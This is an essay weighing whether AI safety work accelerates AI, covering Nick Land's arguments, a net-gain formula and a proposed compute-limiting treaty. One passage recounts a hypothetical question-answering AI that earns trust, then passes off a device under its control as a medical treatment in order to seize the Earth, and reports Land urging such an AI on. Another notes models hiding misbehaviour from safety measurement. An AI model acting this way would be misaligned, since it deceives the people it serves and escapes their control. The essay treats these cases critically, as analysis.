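# Is preventing AI catastrophe just another way of accelerating AI?

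## The argument, and what counts as acceleration

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. AI accelerationism is the view that AI should develop faster, or that nobody can hold it back. Häggström (2024) treats the two as natural antagonists in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, but one argument holds that they lead to the same outcome. According to this argument, anyone who wants to avoid an AI catastrophe but rejects world government has already accepted that machine intelligence will keep growing, and any safety work they do after that only helps it grow.

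Catastrophe has a narrow and a wide sense in this debate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of rules for slowing AI down, defines it narrowly as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, with systems pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) also counts events that kill hundreds of millions or billions of people without ending the species. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task. Nielsen thinks the danger lies in the power such systems confer, whether a machine or a person wields it, so a superintelligence that did exactly what its owner told it to do could still cause a catastrophe.

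Technical safety work has a fairly settled list of parts. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the list to an earlier agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which named five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking (a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted), oversight of systems whose work people cannot fully check, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. Later research falls mostly under alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend; control, which limits what a badly behaved system can do; and interpretability, which examines the inner workings of models. Technical work also includes testing systems for dangerous abilities. Policy work aimed at slowing AI down is a more recent part of safety work. Häggström recalls that safety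 researchers treated talk of slowing AI as more or less taboo, for fear of looking like Luddites, and he dates the change in attitude to essays from 2022.

Häggström classes the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the computer scientist Yann LeCun as accelerationists because they fear overcaution and regulation more than they fear AI. The label is Häggström's, and people who choose it for themselves mostly belong to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement for faster research on AI capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, regardless of how people use them. An older and darker strand of accelerationism comes from the philosopher Nick Land, who holds that intelligence cannot be contained. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev list accelerationists as one of three groups whose stories about AI shape its governance, along with critical scholars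 of AI and people who stress existential risk.

### The argument in six steps

Laid out in order, the argument goes like this:

1. Humanity avoids an AI catastrophe only if nobody builds dangerous AI, or if somebody builds it and it goes well.
2. Only a world government could keep everybody from building it for good.
3. The safety policy in question does without a world government.
4. So the policy accepts that AI development will go on uncontained.
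5. The safety work that remains makes AI more usable or brings it sooner.
6. So preventing catastrophe is a form of acceleration.

World government means an authority that can bind every state and developer and enforce its rules against any that refuse. Containment means keeping AI development everywhere below a chosen level of capability for as long as desired. The six steps are a reconstruction. No single text is known to state them all, and writers who accept one premise often reject the next.

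Step 1 is nearly true by definition if "dangerous" means able to cause a catastrophe. Its substantive claim is that somebody could build such a system. Häggström argues that machines far better than people at the skills needed to take over the world could be built fairly soon, and that they may acquire goals quite unlike ours unless developers take great care.

The nearest support for step 2 in Nielsen is a remark about what happens after alignment succeeds. He writes that unless one organisation with an aligned superintelligence rises to "totalitarian dominance", other parties will build their own. That remark concerns the spread of an existing technology, which is harder to stop than its first appearance. He concludes that governance must change a great deal, but he does not ask for a world state. Advocates of a treaty to halt advanced AI deny step 2 outright, since they think an agreement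 among states could halt it.

Step 5 has the most developed defence. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) says that alignment researchers do reduce some risks, but also make superintelligence far easier to develop commercially, which speeds up the arrival of the capabilities he fears. He calls much of this work "market-supplied safety" that companies would pay for anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions and governments want products that behave. He believes that nearly all technical alignment work at the leading companies also serves their business goals. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might move from human-level ability to superintelligence, gives a second reason. Difficulties with alignment may hold capability back directly, since an uncontrollable system is of little use for automated research or in a product. If so, solving those difficulties would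 also speed up capability progress.

Both works argue for a mechanism, but neither estimates how many months it speeds AI up by. Nielsen's argument is also narrower than step 5. He asks whether a piece of safety work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, and he recommends work that builds capacity elsewhere. His objection therefore applies to most alignment research but not to much of what people call safety.

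Émile Torres, a critic of both camps, holds a similar view. As Häggström reports it, Torres thinks that safety advocates and accelerationists descend from the same cluster of futurist movements, and that safety advocates will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they feel that alignment is adequately solved. Häggström used to find this pairing absurd, but he now concedes that it has some support, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI and went on racing. Still, step 6 is about when dangerous AI arrives, and a shared ancestry and a forecast of future conduct are little evidence of how safety work affects that date.

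### How fast, how far, and which kinds first

Hobbhahn and Räuker, in a forum post on the trade-offs, define acceleration loosely as everything that increases the pace of AI development. In the strict sense, an action accelerates AI only if it makes a given level of capability arrive earlier than it would have without that action. If one laboratory publishes a method that another would have found two months later, the publication brought the method forward by two months, however important the method turned out to be.

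People also use "acceleration" loosely to cover how far AI development eventually goes and which kinds of AI come first. Speed, extent and order can vary separately. Suppose, using an invented date, that dangerous AI would arrive in 2036 if nobody interfered. A temporary ten-year moratorium might delay it until 2046 without changing how far AI eventually goes. A permanent cap on capability, with no restrictions below it, would change how far AI goes but might not slow progress up to the cap. And a programme that brought tools for detecting new viruses into use before tools for designing them could change the order without changing when the design tools arrive.

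Step 4 is the claim that, without a world government, no policy can keep AI capability below a ceiling forever. That is a claim about how far AI goes, while step 6 is about how fast it comes. The moratorium in the example is consistent with step 4 and still delays dangerous AI by ten years, so accepting that AI will arrive is not the same as hastening it. The difference is easy to miss because "accelerationism" covers two views, that nobody can hold AI back for good and that it ought to go faster. Someone who accepts step 4 holds the first view but may reject the second. Whether they actually speed AI up depends entirely on step 5.

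Not everyone accepts step 4 either. Nielsen argues that technology doesn't follow a fixed path, because the number of possible inventions grows so fast that almost all of them will never exist, and ideas and institutions influence which ones do. This is a reason to doubt that technologies are inevitable in general, but it is weaker for superintelligence, because several rich companies are trying to build it.

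A related argument concerns only how powerful AI becomes. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse. In the analogy, AI is the climber and safety measures are the chalk. The argument's premises are that a safety failure will occur, that the outcome will be worse the more powerful AI is when it first fails, and that safety measures raise the level of power at which it first fails. It follows that safety measures do harm, even if they don't make AI arrive any sooner.

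Cappelen and colleagues sort replies to the argument by the premise each one attacks. Optimists say that safety can improve faster than the danger grows, so failure is not certain. Mitigators accept that failure will happen and try to limit the damage. Holists look beyond the first failure, to what people learn from it or to the good that AI does in the meantime. Cappelen and colleagues think all three replies face serious difficulties, largely because safety measures must work almost perfectly, while harm requires no precision. But much of the argument's force comes from the certainty of failure, which safety researchers hope to change.

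The order in which technologies arrive matters because a defence is most useful if it exists before the attack it guards against. Differential development means speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology, instead of changing the pace of everything. Defensive acceleration is a programme built on this idea. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) applies it to AI systems that do AI research. Such systems could speed up work on both capabilities and safety, so much depends on whether offensive capabilities arrive before the defences against them. The paper warns that safety may fall behind because it is harder to measure, since a model that hides its misbehaviour can make safety appear to have improved.

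### Three senses of "separable"

Step 5 assumes that we cannot make AI safer without capability side effects. A capability side effect is a gain in general capability, or in the money and people drawn to AI, that results from safety work. Whether safety can be separated from these side effects depends on what counts as separating them.

Alignment and capability are easy to distinguish in concept. The orthogonality thesis, which Häggström defends, states that almost any final goal is compatible with arbitrarily high intelligence. If that is right, what a system wants can change while what it can do stays fixed, and vice versa. The distinction is less clear in some cases. For example, understanding what people mean by a request makes an assistant both better aligned and better at its job.

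Safety and capability are distinct concepts, but a single technique may advance both. Hobbhahn and Räuker mention researchers who stumble on a more efficient way to train models while working on alignment, or who learn how to set up clusters of chips from working with large models. Even a result kept secret can leak, or can spur competitors by proving that something is feasible. On the other hand, a test for dangerous abilities may not change the capability of the model it tests. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes a 1955 essay in which John von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He was thinking chiefly of nuclear weapons and climate control, and was contrasting good and bad uses of the same discovery. Safety research might still produce a method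 that doesn't affect capability, but one has to examine the particular method to find out.

A safety technique can also accelerate AI through the incentives of those who use it. A company can adopt a method that adds nothing to capability, win customers with the safer product, and spend the revenue on its next, larger model. Competition can also cancel the safety benefit even when the technique has no side effects. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Each gains by arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger it creates by rushing. In the model, when the companies race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top human experts, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on the share of computing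 power that goes into research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent.

This model assumes that safety research adds nothing to capability. When Gan requires every company to put a quarter of its computing power into safety, the chance of catastrophe under racing falls only from 75 to about 54 per cent. The companies keep racing because each still gains from speed. The figures, which Gan offers as an illustration rather than an estimate, come from his own assumptions and a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They also support step 5 less than one might expect, because safety work can fail to slow a race without speeding it up.

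### A yardstick for net gain

Some safety work probably does bring AI forward, so the practical question is how much acceleration to accept for a given gain in safety. Hobbhahn and Räuker describe a range of attitudes. At one end, people think anything that makes advanced AI come earlier is bad. In the middle, some tolerate acceleration as a side effect of alignment research, and others seek it so that careful developers control who gets the technology. At the other end, people think the alignment problem is essentially solved and want AI as soon as possible. Hobbhahn and Räuker set this last view aside because few people in their circle held it, and they found none of the others clearly best.

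A simple sum gives one. Suppose that people do r units of safety work every year in any case, and that dangerous AI would arrive T years from now. By then they will have done rT units. A project now adds S units and brings the arrival forward by t years. The total on arrival becomes r(T − t) + S. Subtract rT, and the project has changed the total by

S − rt.

So it is a net gain only if S is greater than r times t. This condition doesn't depend on the original date T, which is useful because nobody knows T.

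In an invented example, other people do r = 100 units of safety work a year and the project adds S = 40 units. If the project brings dangerous AI forward by a quarter of a year, it loses 25 units of other people's work, for a net gain of 15. If it brings dangerous AI forward by half a year, it loses 50 units, for a net loss of 10. The break-even point is S divided by r, which is 0.4 years, or a little under five months. If other people did twice as much safety work, the same project would break even at 0.2 years. A project that delays dangerous AI has a negative t, so both terms add to the gain, provided that safety work continues during the delay.

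The formula treats every unit of safety work as equal, whenever it is done. Late work may well be worth more, because researchers can study and use models closer to the dangerous ones. Gan allows for this in the paper on risk ceilings, but cautions that waiting leaves earlier dangers unaddressed. If we assume, for illustration, that the work lost at the end counts double, the quarter-year acceleration would remove 50 units instead of 25, and the gain of 15 would become a loss of 10. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related point that if new systems replace old ones twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use the systems at any given level for safety research. The important quantity is then the number of months AI spends at the levels where safety work is most productive, which a single figure for t doesn't capture.

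Delay also has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. Patients and customers wait longer for AI's benefits. A less careful developer may catch up. Unused computing power and know-how may build up during a pause (an "overhang") and allow a fast catch-up afterwards. In the scenario in Gan's paper on risk ceilings, a policy of learning about safety first and developing later cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services.

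Delay can even increase the danger. Gan's racing model separates the risk from having AI models in use, which accumulates each month, from the risk of training stronger ones, which accumulates with each gain in capability. Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the world to each level for more months. Gan defines the value of a month as the net fall in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. At racing speed in his main scenario, the value is 0.083, which lowers the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe by roughly two percentage points. Under other assumptions the value is negative and delay makes things worse, for example if all the danger comes from having models in use, stronger models are no more dangerous than weaker ones, and each month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge.

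All of this assumes that someone can quantify S and r. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. For now both are matters of judgment, and so is t, which depends on when other developers would have reached the same point without the project.

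## Nick Land's case that intelligence cannot be contained

Nick Land taught philosophy at Warwick University in the 1990s and founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit there, the collective where accelerationism originated. He later moved to Shanghai and became a leading writer of neoreaction, a far-right movement of bloggers opposed to democracy. An alt-right press has published his collected posts, and Spike Art Magazine's *Nick Land November* accuses him of rampant antisemitism.

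Land's argument about AI can be judged separately from his politics. He makes it in short posts on his blog, Xenosystems, chiefly "Against Orthogonality", "Will-to-Think" and "Pythia Unbound". Some drives, such as staying alive, gathering resources and improving oneself, help with any goal, and Land holds that these drives are the only real purposes. He argues that an intelligence devoted to improving itself will outcompete one that serves goals set from outside, so anyone who tries to constrain intelligence will lose to someone who doesn't.

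If Land is right, limits on AI capability will fail. So will alignment, which tries to control an AI's goals without limiting its capability. The argument that safety work amounts to acceleration requires only that limits on capability fail.

### Any intelligence, any goal

Land argues against the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind with nearly any level of intelligence could have nearly any goal. Häggström defends the thesis, and Taylor quotes it in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording.

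The usual example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* makes the idea less strange by imagining an alien who pays us a million dollars for every paperclip we produce. We could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty. For each plan π, we would estimate the expected number of paperclips, E[N | π], and choose the plan with the highest estimate. The search would work the same way if N stood for patients cured. An AI could run the same search without being paid, simply because N was what it wanted. In its strong form, the thesis adds that such an agent's goal makes it no harder to create, except to the extent that the goal is hard to compute.

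This is a claim about which minds are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes it from a much stronger claim that often replaces it in debate, which is that intelligence and motives are almost unrelated and AI is therefore extremely unlikely to be aligned. The stronger claim needs evidence about how people build AI systems, which a thesis about possibility can't provide.

Safety researchers' fear and hope both rest on the possibility claim. If it is true, a very capable AI might care nothing for people, but it might also keep a goal that people chose for it. Land thinks a superintelligent paperclip maker and a superintelligence that stays loyal to human values are both absurd.

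### Drives that serve every goal

Land starts from researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any advanced AI would try to preserve itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can't make any once someone switches it off, and it can make more with more steel and better designs. Philosophers call aims like these instrumental because an agent has them for the sake of something else, unlike final or terminal goals, which it has for their own sake.

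In "Against Orthogonality", Land argues that Omohundro's drives serve no separate final goal, because they "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He says that in natural history, final values have only ever come about through "hypertrophy of an instrumental value", meaning that a useful habit grows until creatures pursue it for its own sake. Curiosity is a plausible example. It presumably helped our ancestors find food, and some of their descendants now spend their lives on abstract mathematics.

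But a mathematician who loves mathematics for its own sake has a final goal, wherever that love came from. If means can turn into ends, then there are ends other than survival and growth, and Land's history describes how they arose. The usefulness of a drive also doesn't show that it serves no further goal. Money helps people get almost anything they want, but most people still want it for the sake of other things. An AI whose final goal was to make paperclips would gather resources as eagerly as Land's ideal intelligence, perhaps for so long that nobody could tell the two apart, but it would eventually use those resources to make paperclips.

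Land also argues, in a post called "Stupid Monsters", that an advanced intelligence has to work on itself, so it will examine its goals as well as its methods and won't keep pursuing a silly one. As evidence he offers evolution, which selected our ancestors for spreading their genes but produced people who use contraception. Jessica Taylor, who writes online about AI and philosophy, wrote a long and largely sympathetic review of *Xenosystems*, the book of Land's posts, but she does not find this a strong argument against the possibility of a paperclip maker. She notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, uses the same example to show that alignment is hard. The example supports Yudkowsky's point better, because it shows that a selection process can fail to instil the goal it selects for, while the people who use contraception have not all replaced that goal with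 a desire for more intelligence.

### Would self-improvement win?

Land's claim about competition might be true even if his claim about purposes is false. If an AI can have any goal at all, he could still be right that a system whose goal is to improve itself beats every system with a different goal.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Two AI systems start out equal, and each can grow by 10 per cent a year if it puts all its output into improving itself. One does so, while the other spends a tenth of its output on paperclips and grows by 9 per cent. After a century the self-improver is about two and a half times as large as its rival, and after five centuries it is nearly a hundred times as large.

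However, the paperclip maker can put off making paperclips until it has no rivals left, growing at 10 per cent in the meantime and never falling behind. On this view, the winner of the race may have any goal, as long as it is willing to wait before pursuing it.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay that restates Land's case, offers an answer to this. It is more cautious than Land, granting that a brilliant paperclip maker could exist and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it. But it disputes that such a goal would last in a system that keeps reflecting, rebuilding itself and competing, because keeping the goal puts the system at a disadvantage. The system has to keep working out which arrangements of matter count as paperclips as its understanding of physics improves, go on caring about them after discovering that the goal was an accident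 of its training, and reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. A rival that values intelligence for its own sake would supposedly avoid this disadvantage.

How much this matters depends on how much of its output the paperclip maker must use to maintain its goal, and the essay gives no figure. If it used a thousandth, it would grow by 9.99 per cent a year, and after a century its rival would be less than 1 per cent ahead. Many other things could decide a contest that close, including luck and a head start. The rival must also use some of its output to keep working out what counts as intelligence as its ideas change.

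It isn't obvious that the most intelligent system wins. A reader of the essay points to ants, which flourish without much intelligence because they fit their surroundings. Software is easy to copy, so swarms of simple programs that change quickly might beat a few sophisticated ones. The author replies that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. This is a fair reply about ants, which evolve slowly, but the reader was imagining programs that change quickly.

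The essay lists findings that would count against its argument. One would be that increasingly capable models keep the literal goals of their training even when their understanding of the world changes greatly. Another would be that, in complex environments, agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence. Researchers could look for both on a small scale, though results from today's systems might not apply to a superintelligence.

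### Gandhi's pill

"Will-to-Think" turns from what will happen to what we ought to want. It discusses a thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he foresees the murders and opposes them now. Writers on AI use the story to explain why an intelligent agent would protect its present goals, since any change to them would lead to actions it now opposes.

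Land changes the pill so that it would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values, perhaps radically. Gandhi can't judge those changes in advance because only someone who has taken the pill could think them through. Land calls wanting to take it the will-to-think. He sees only two options, and reduces the choice to whether we trust anything more than intelligence to guide us to do the right thing. He says answering yes is "self-destructively contradictory", since anyone who gives reasons for refusing the pill is already relying on thought. He adds that it is historically unsustainable.

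Gandhi has more than two options, though. He could look for another way to become more intelligent, with less risk to his values. He could take a smaller dose and see what happened, or first spend some years thinking about what it would mean for a change of values to be an improvement. AI developers have similar choices. They can build a slightly more capable system and study it before deciding about the next one.

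The charge of contradiction doesn't hold up either. I can reason that I shouldn't take a drug that would alter my character, just as I can reason that I shouldn't drive after drinking. Relying on thought to make a decision doesn't commit anyone to wanting as much of it as possible, whatever the consequences. The person who woke up after taking the pill would be better at achieving their own goals, but Gandhi wanted to know whether those goals would be worth achieving. Taylor says in her review that she would take the pill, but when readers objected to the two-way choice, she agreed that Land is overconfident and called the pill unrealistic. She thinks the story's lesson is that thinking a great deal will in practice change what people value. That is probably true of many people, but it is a much weaker claim than that we have a duty to create superior minds.

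The remaining claim is that refusal can't last, because someone who takes the small dose may lose to someone who takes the large one. The pill example therefore depends on the argument from competition and adds little to it.

Land uses "Pythia", the name of the priestess who gave the oracle at Delphi, for an unconstrained superintelligence. He ends the post by declaring that, since whatever we want leads through Pythia, "what we really want, is Pythia". This again mistakes a means for an end. I might have to cross a bridge to reach every place I want to visit, without wanting the bridge for its own sake.

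In "Pythia Unbound" Land responds to a scenario about a question-answering AI whose only goal is to have someone press its reward button. The AI gives good answers until people trust it, then supplies a design for a supposed medical treatment that is really a tiny machine under its control, and converts the Earth into equipment for pressing and guarding the button. Land cheers the AI on but urges it to forget the button and turn the solar system into a computer for its own growth. This advice is odd coming from him, because if self-improvement were the only purpose an advanced intelligence could have, the AI wouldn't need to be urged to pursue it.

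### Competition needs competitors

A government that controlled all advanced AI could give it a goal and keep that goal in place, because no rival would exist to gain from its restraint. Land's argument has no force in such a world. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats this as the hardest objection to its thesis, and replies that a sole ruler would still need great intelligence for as long as it ruled, to watch for new threats, repair itself and keep its successors in line. That may well be true, but a ruler can maintain that intelligence to serve its goal, much as a state can pay for an army without wanting war for its own sake.

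Land would hate such a government. In Synthetic Zero's interview *The Only Thing I Would Impose is Fragmentation* (2017), he criticises people who think that larger unions with more common rules are always better, and says that history has turned against them and now tends towards disintegration. d'Ancona's *Nick Land the dark magus of AI* quotes him calling modern liberalism "a globalist, universalist, moralistic monster". In these remarks Land makes a political forecast and states a strong preference, but he doesn't prove that no authority could ever bind everyone. His case that intelligence cannot be contained therefore assumes there is no world government, and can't be used to show that one is impossible. People who reject world government for their own reasons grant him part of that assumption, but they may still hope that states can restrain one another by agreement. Whether that would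 work depends on whether anyone could enforce the agreement.

Taylor goes further and argues that Land's own theory of government seems to allow a permanent ruler. The theory builds on neocameralism, the blogger Curtis Yarvin's proposal that states operate like companies with a chief executive. Land imagines many such states trying out different arrangements. States with bad arrangements lose people and money or collapse, and people who can't agree may leave and set up elsewhere. A successful state uses these failures and departures to correct itself before competition destroys it.

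Taylor considers a state that has become very good at this kind of learning. It could use Land's theory to predict which arrangement would win a contest between rivals, and adopt it without holding the contest. People who left would gain nothing, since they would end up with much the same arrangement in a smaller and less efficient country. So the regime would have no serious rivals and could last indefinitely. Taylor argues that either Land's theory isn't good enough for this, in which case he is wrong about government, or it is, and the competition he considers endless can end.

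I think the second half of this dilemma is stronger than the first. A theory can describe competition between states correctly without being precise enough to predict the winner, just as the theory of evolution is correct but can't predict which species will exist in a million years. Taylor isn't sure that Land would disagree with her. The regime she describes would also offer little hope of containment, because it lasts by doing whatever competition would have rewarded. If competition rewards more intelligence, the regime will build it. To hold AI below a ceiling, a government would have to be secure enough to accept a competitive disadvantage.

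### Taylor's three camps

Taylor also uses Land's ideas to sort people by what they want from AI. Landian accelerationists welcome uncontrolled growth of machine intelligence and move elsewhere when someone tries to stop them. Those she calls FAI accelerationists want a friendly AI, a superintelligence with values close to those people would hold after long reflection. Ordinary decelerationists want a good life among family and friends and worry that advanced AI would spoil it.

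Land has admirers with money and influence. According to Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, Marc Andreessen lists Land as a "patron saint" of his thinking. Häggström counts Andreessen among the accelerationists, but admiring Land isn't enough to make him a Landian in Taylor's sense, since someone can want faster AI because he expects it to make people richer.

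In her review, Taylor argues that her first two camps would agree about most things for the next million years or so. Whatever its final goal, she says, a superintelligence would want to turn much of the Earth into computing hardware, harvest the Sun's energy faster and send self-copying probes across the galaxy. It would matter only much later whether the probes built something like a human utopia or a great many paperclips. If she is right, people who work on friendly AI and people who want AI without limits are working toward much the same future for a very long time.

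This depends on what people would want after reflection. Taylor expects them to want very different things from what they want now, and she supposes that a friendly AI would replace biological life with simulations or tiny machines. If people still wanted to live on Earth as they do now, a friendly AI would leave the planet alone, and the two camps would diverge from the start. Most readers would care immediately whether a superintelligence kept them alive or used them as raw material.

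Even on Taylor's assumptions, supporters of friendly AI and Landians agree about what a superintelligence should do once it exists, but not about when to build it. She expects the supporters of friendly AI to find their task very hard, and to join ordinary decelerationists in trying to slow the Landians down to gain time. She sees a hint of this alliance in the fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. So the people in her scheme who share the Landians' long-term ambitions are also trying to delay advanced AI, which is the opposite of acceleration in the strict sense.

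Taylor thinks an indefinite ban is probably infeasible, because money and research would move to encrypted channels and to countries with looser rules. She would also find it a great intellectual disappointment if such a ban worked. She offers no detailed evidence that the work would move, and a project that needs huge data centres would seem harder to hide than a small group with a few computers. Her doubt applies only to a permanent ban, and she allows that human cognitive enhancement or the copying of human brains into computers could change the situation.

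### Right about competition, wrong about values

Land may be right that rivals will always defeat attempts to hold AI back, but wrong that all advanced intelligences end up wanting the same thing. This position seems to me more defensible than his own. If so, AI will become as powerful as competition can make it, and how it uses that power will depend on the goals of whichever systems win.

Alignment then matters more than it would if containment were possible. We couldn't avoid superintelligence, but we could still influence whether the winner cared about people. The most useful alignment methods would be the ones that burden developers least, since a system made much slower or weaker by its alignment method would lose to systems without it. Researchers would therefore have reason to work on methods that companies would want anyway, which are the ones Nielsen suspects of speeding AI up.

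Yet fierce competition also limits how much any such method can speed things up, since a rival would soon have found it anyway, so t in the formula S − rt is small. Someone who says nobody can hold AI back because rivals will always press on can't easily also claim that one laboratory's safety work greatly changes when AI arrives. The exception would be an obstacle that only safety researchers were trying to remove.

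## A treaty to halt advanced AI, and whether it needs a world government

Nick Land's argument fails if somebody can stop the competitors. According to step 2 of the argument that safety work amounts to acceleration, only a world government could stop them permanently. Perhaps an agreement among states could too.

### From cheap computing to ever wider surveillance

Bostrom (2019), in *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, makes a similar argument about technology in general. He suggests that some level of technological development would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world had left its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes, no authority can make states act together, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will try almost anything. Luckily, the physics of nuclear bombs means that building one takes rare materials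 and a large industry. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, anyone could make one at home, so police in every country would have to watch everybody all the time.

Bostrom only hypothesizes that such an invention awaits us. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a reply to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns that relying too much on governance could do harm.

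Opponents of an indefinite AI pause reason similarly, starting with the financial incentive to break it. A country that broke a worldwide pause could become enormously rich, because AI that can do people's jobs would multiply its workforce. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, even though the reward for becoming one is much smaller.

Breaking the pause would also get cheaper. The price of computing has halved roughly every two or three years since the 1940s. If a ban on making chips raised the price tenfold, a return to that pace would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. Better algorithms reduce the computing a developer needs, and a small team can find one and publish it online. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, anyone with a copy can run it, perhaps on a home computer.

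Each of these trends adds to what inspectors must watch. They start with large data centres, then add any room with a rack of chips, then personal computers, and finally what researchers write to one another. The opponents conclude that a pause of more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join.

One weakness in this reasoning is that it assumes the trends of a booming industry would continue after much of that industry had been shut down. Chips got cheaper because companies spent heavily to sell more of them, and growing budgets helped researchers find many better algorithms. A pause would reduce that spending and those budgets, though nobody knows by how much.

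Some bans have also lasted without a world government. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused nuclear testing in 1958, resumed it a few years later, and in 1963 agreed to stop tests above ground for good. France and China didn't sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, but they eventually stopped too. Many countries ban human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. Still, these bans were easier to keep than a ban on AI would be, because a cloned baby gives a country no advantage over its rivals and a nuclear explosion in the open air is hard to hide.

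### What the draft agreement would require

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, and its Technical Governance Team has written a treaty to prevent that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The halt would end once researchers could show a record of solving alignment problems and governments had controls against misuse. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a draft of a worldwide moratorium, but the MIRI text is unusually detailed, with numbers and deadlines.

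The treaty would limit training runs by their number of floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. States would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller ones without approval. The ban would begin at roughly a third of the computing used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use computing as a stand-in.

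A developer seeking approval for a training run would have to disclose its training code and give officials supervised access to its data. Inspectors from the United States and China would then have to be present in person and agree in writing, and either country's inspectors could refuse. The run could use only methods on an approved list. A new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, could halt the run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

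The rules on chips are meant to prevent secret training. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared site open to inspection. States would have 120 days to find these clusters and submit a register of them, with serial numbers where available, and would have to update it at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips would require 14 days' notice and the agency's approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials certified their destruction.

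The cluster limit helps enforce the training limits. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so a cluster just small enough to escape inspection would need about a hundred weeks, or nearly two years, to reach the banned level. Someone could secretly link several small clusters. The draft forbids this, but enforcing that rule requires monitoring sales and networks as well as buildings.

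Limits on chips alone wouldn't stop progress, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The agency could make exceptions, such as for self-driving cars and medical technology.

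Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If they kept pursuing superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. That wording would cover sabotage and doesn't exclude military force. Every member would have to help with reasonable measures of this kind, or at least not obstruct them.

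### Which powers would be new

Scher and colleagues list precedents for much of this, article by article. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the size of warships and made the signatories scrap dozens. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their strategic weapons were, and the treaty led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, which one member can demand at a suspicious site in another, and the United States passed a law to make its private companies comply. Governments also adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people before such weapons came into wide use.

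Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, doesn't belong to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it allows inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It could accept chip inspections in the same way. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such precedents show that states can agree to these measures, but not whether the measures would work for AI.

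Other parts of the AI proposal would go further than anything in those treaties. American and Chinese inspectors could each veto a medium-sized training run in Brazil or France, even if that country's government had approved it. The agency's director could tighten the limits on training, chips and research at once, for thirty days, without waiting for the governing council to agree. Governments have long restricted the publication of nuclear research, but the limits on AI research would cover a fast-growing commercial field, and inspectors would question scientists about their ideas. States have also used sanctions and force to stop nuclear programmes, but the AI treaty would ask its members to support action against countries that never signed it, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't do.

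Whether such a coalition would amount to a world government depends on how broadly the term is defined, but it would resemble a cartel of two great powers more than a state. It would have authority only over AI. It would try to bind nearly every state and developer, but it couldn't bind the United States or China. Those two countries would be the founding members of its governing council, every new council decision would need both to agree, and either could veto the technical agency.

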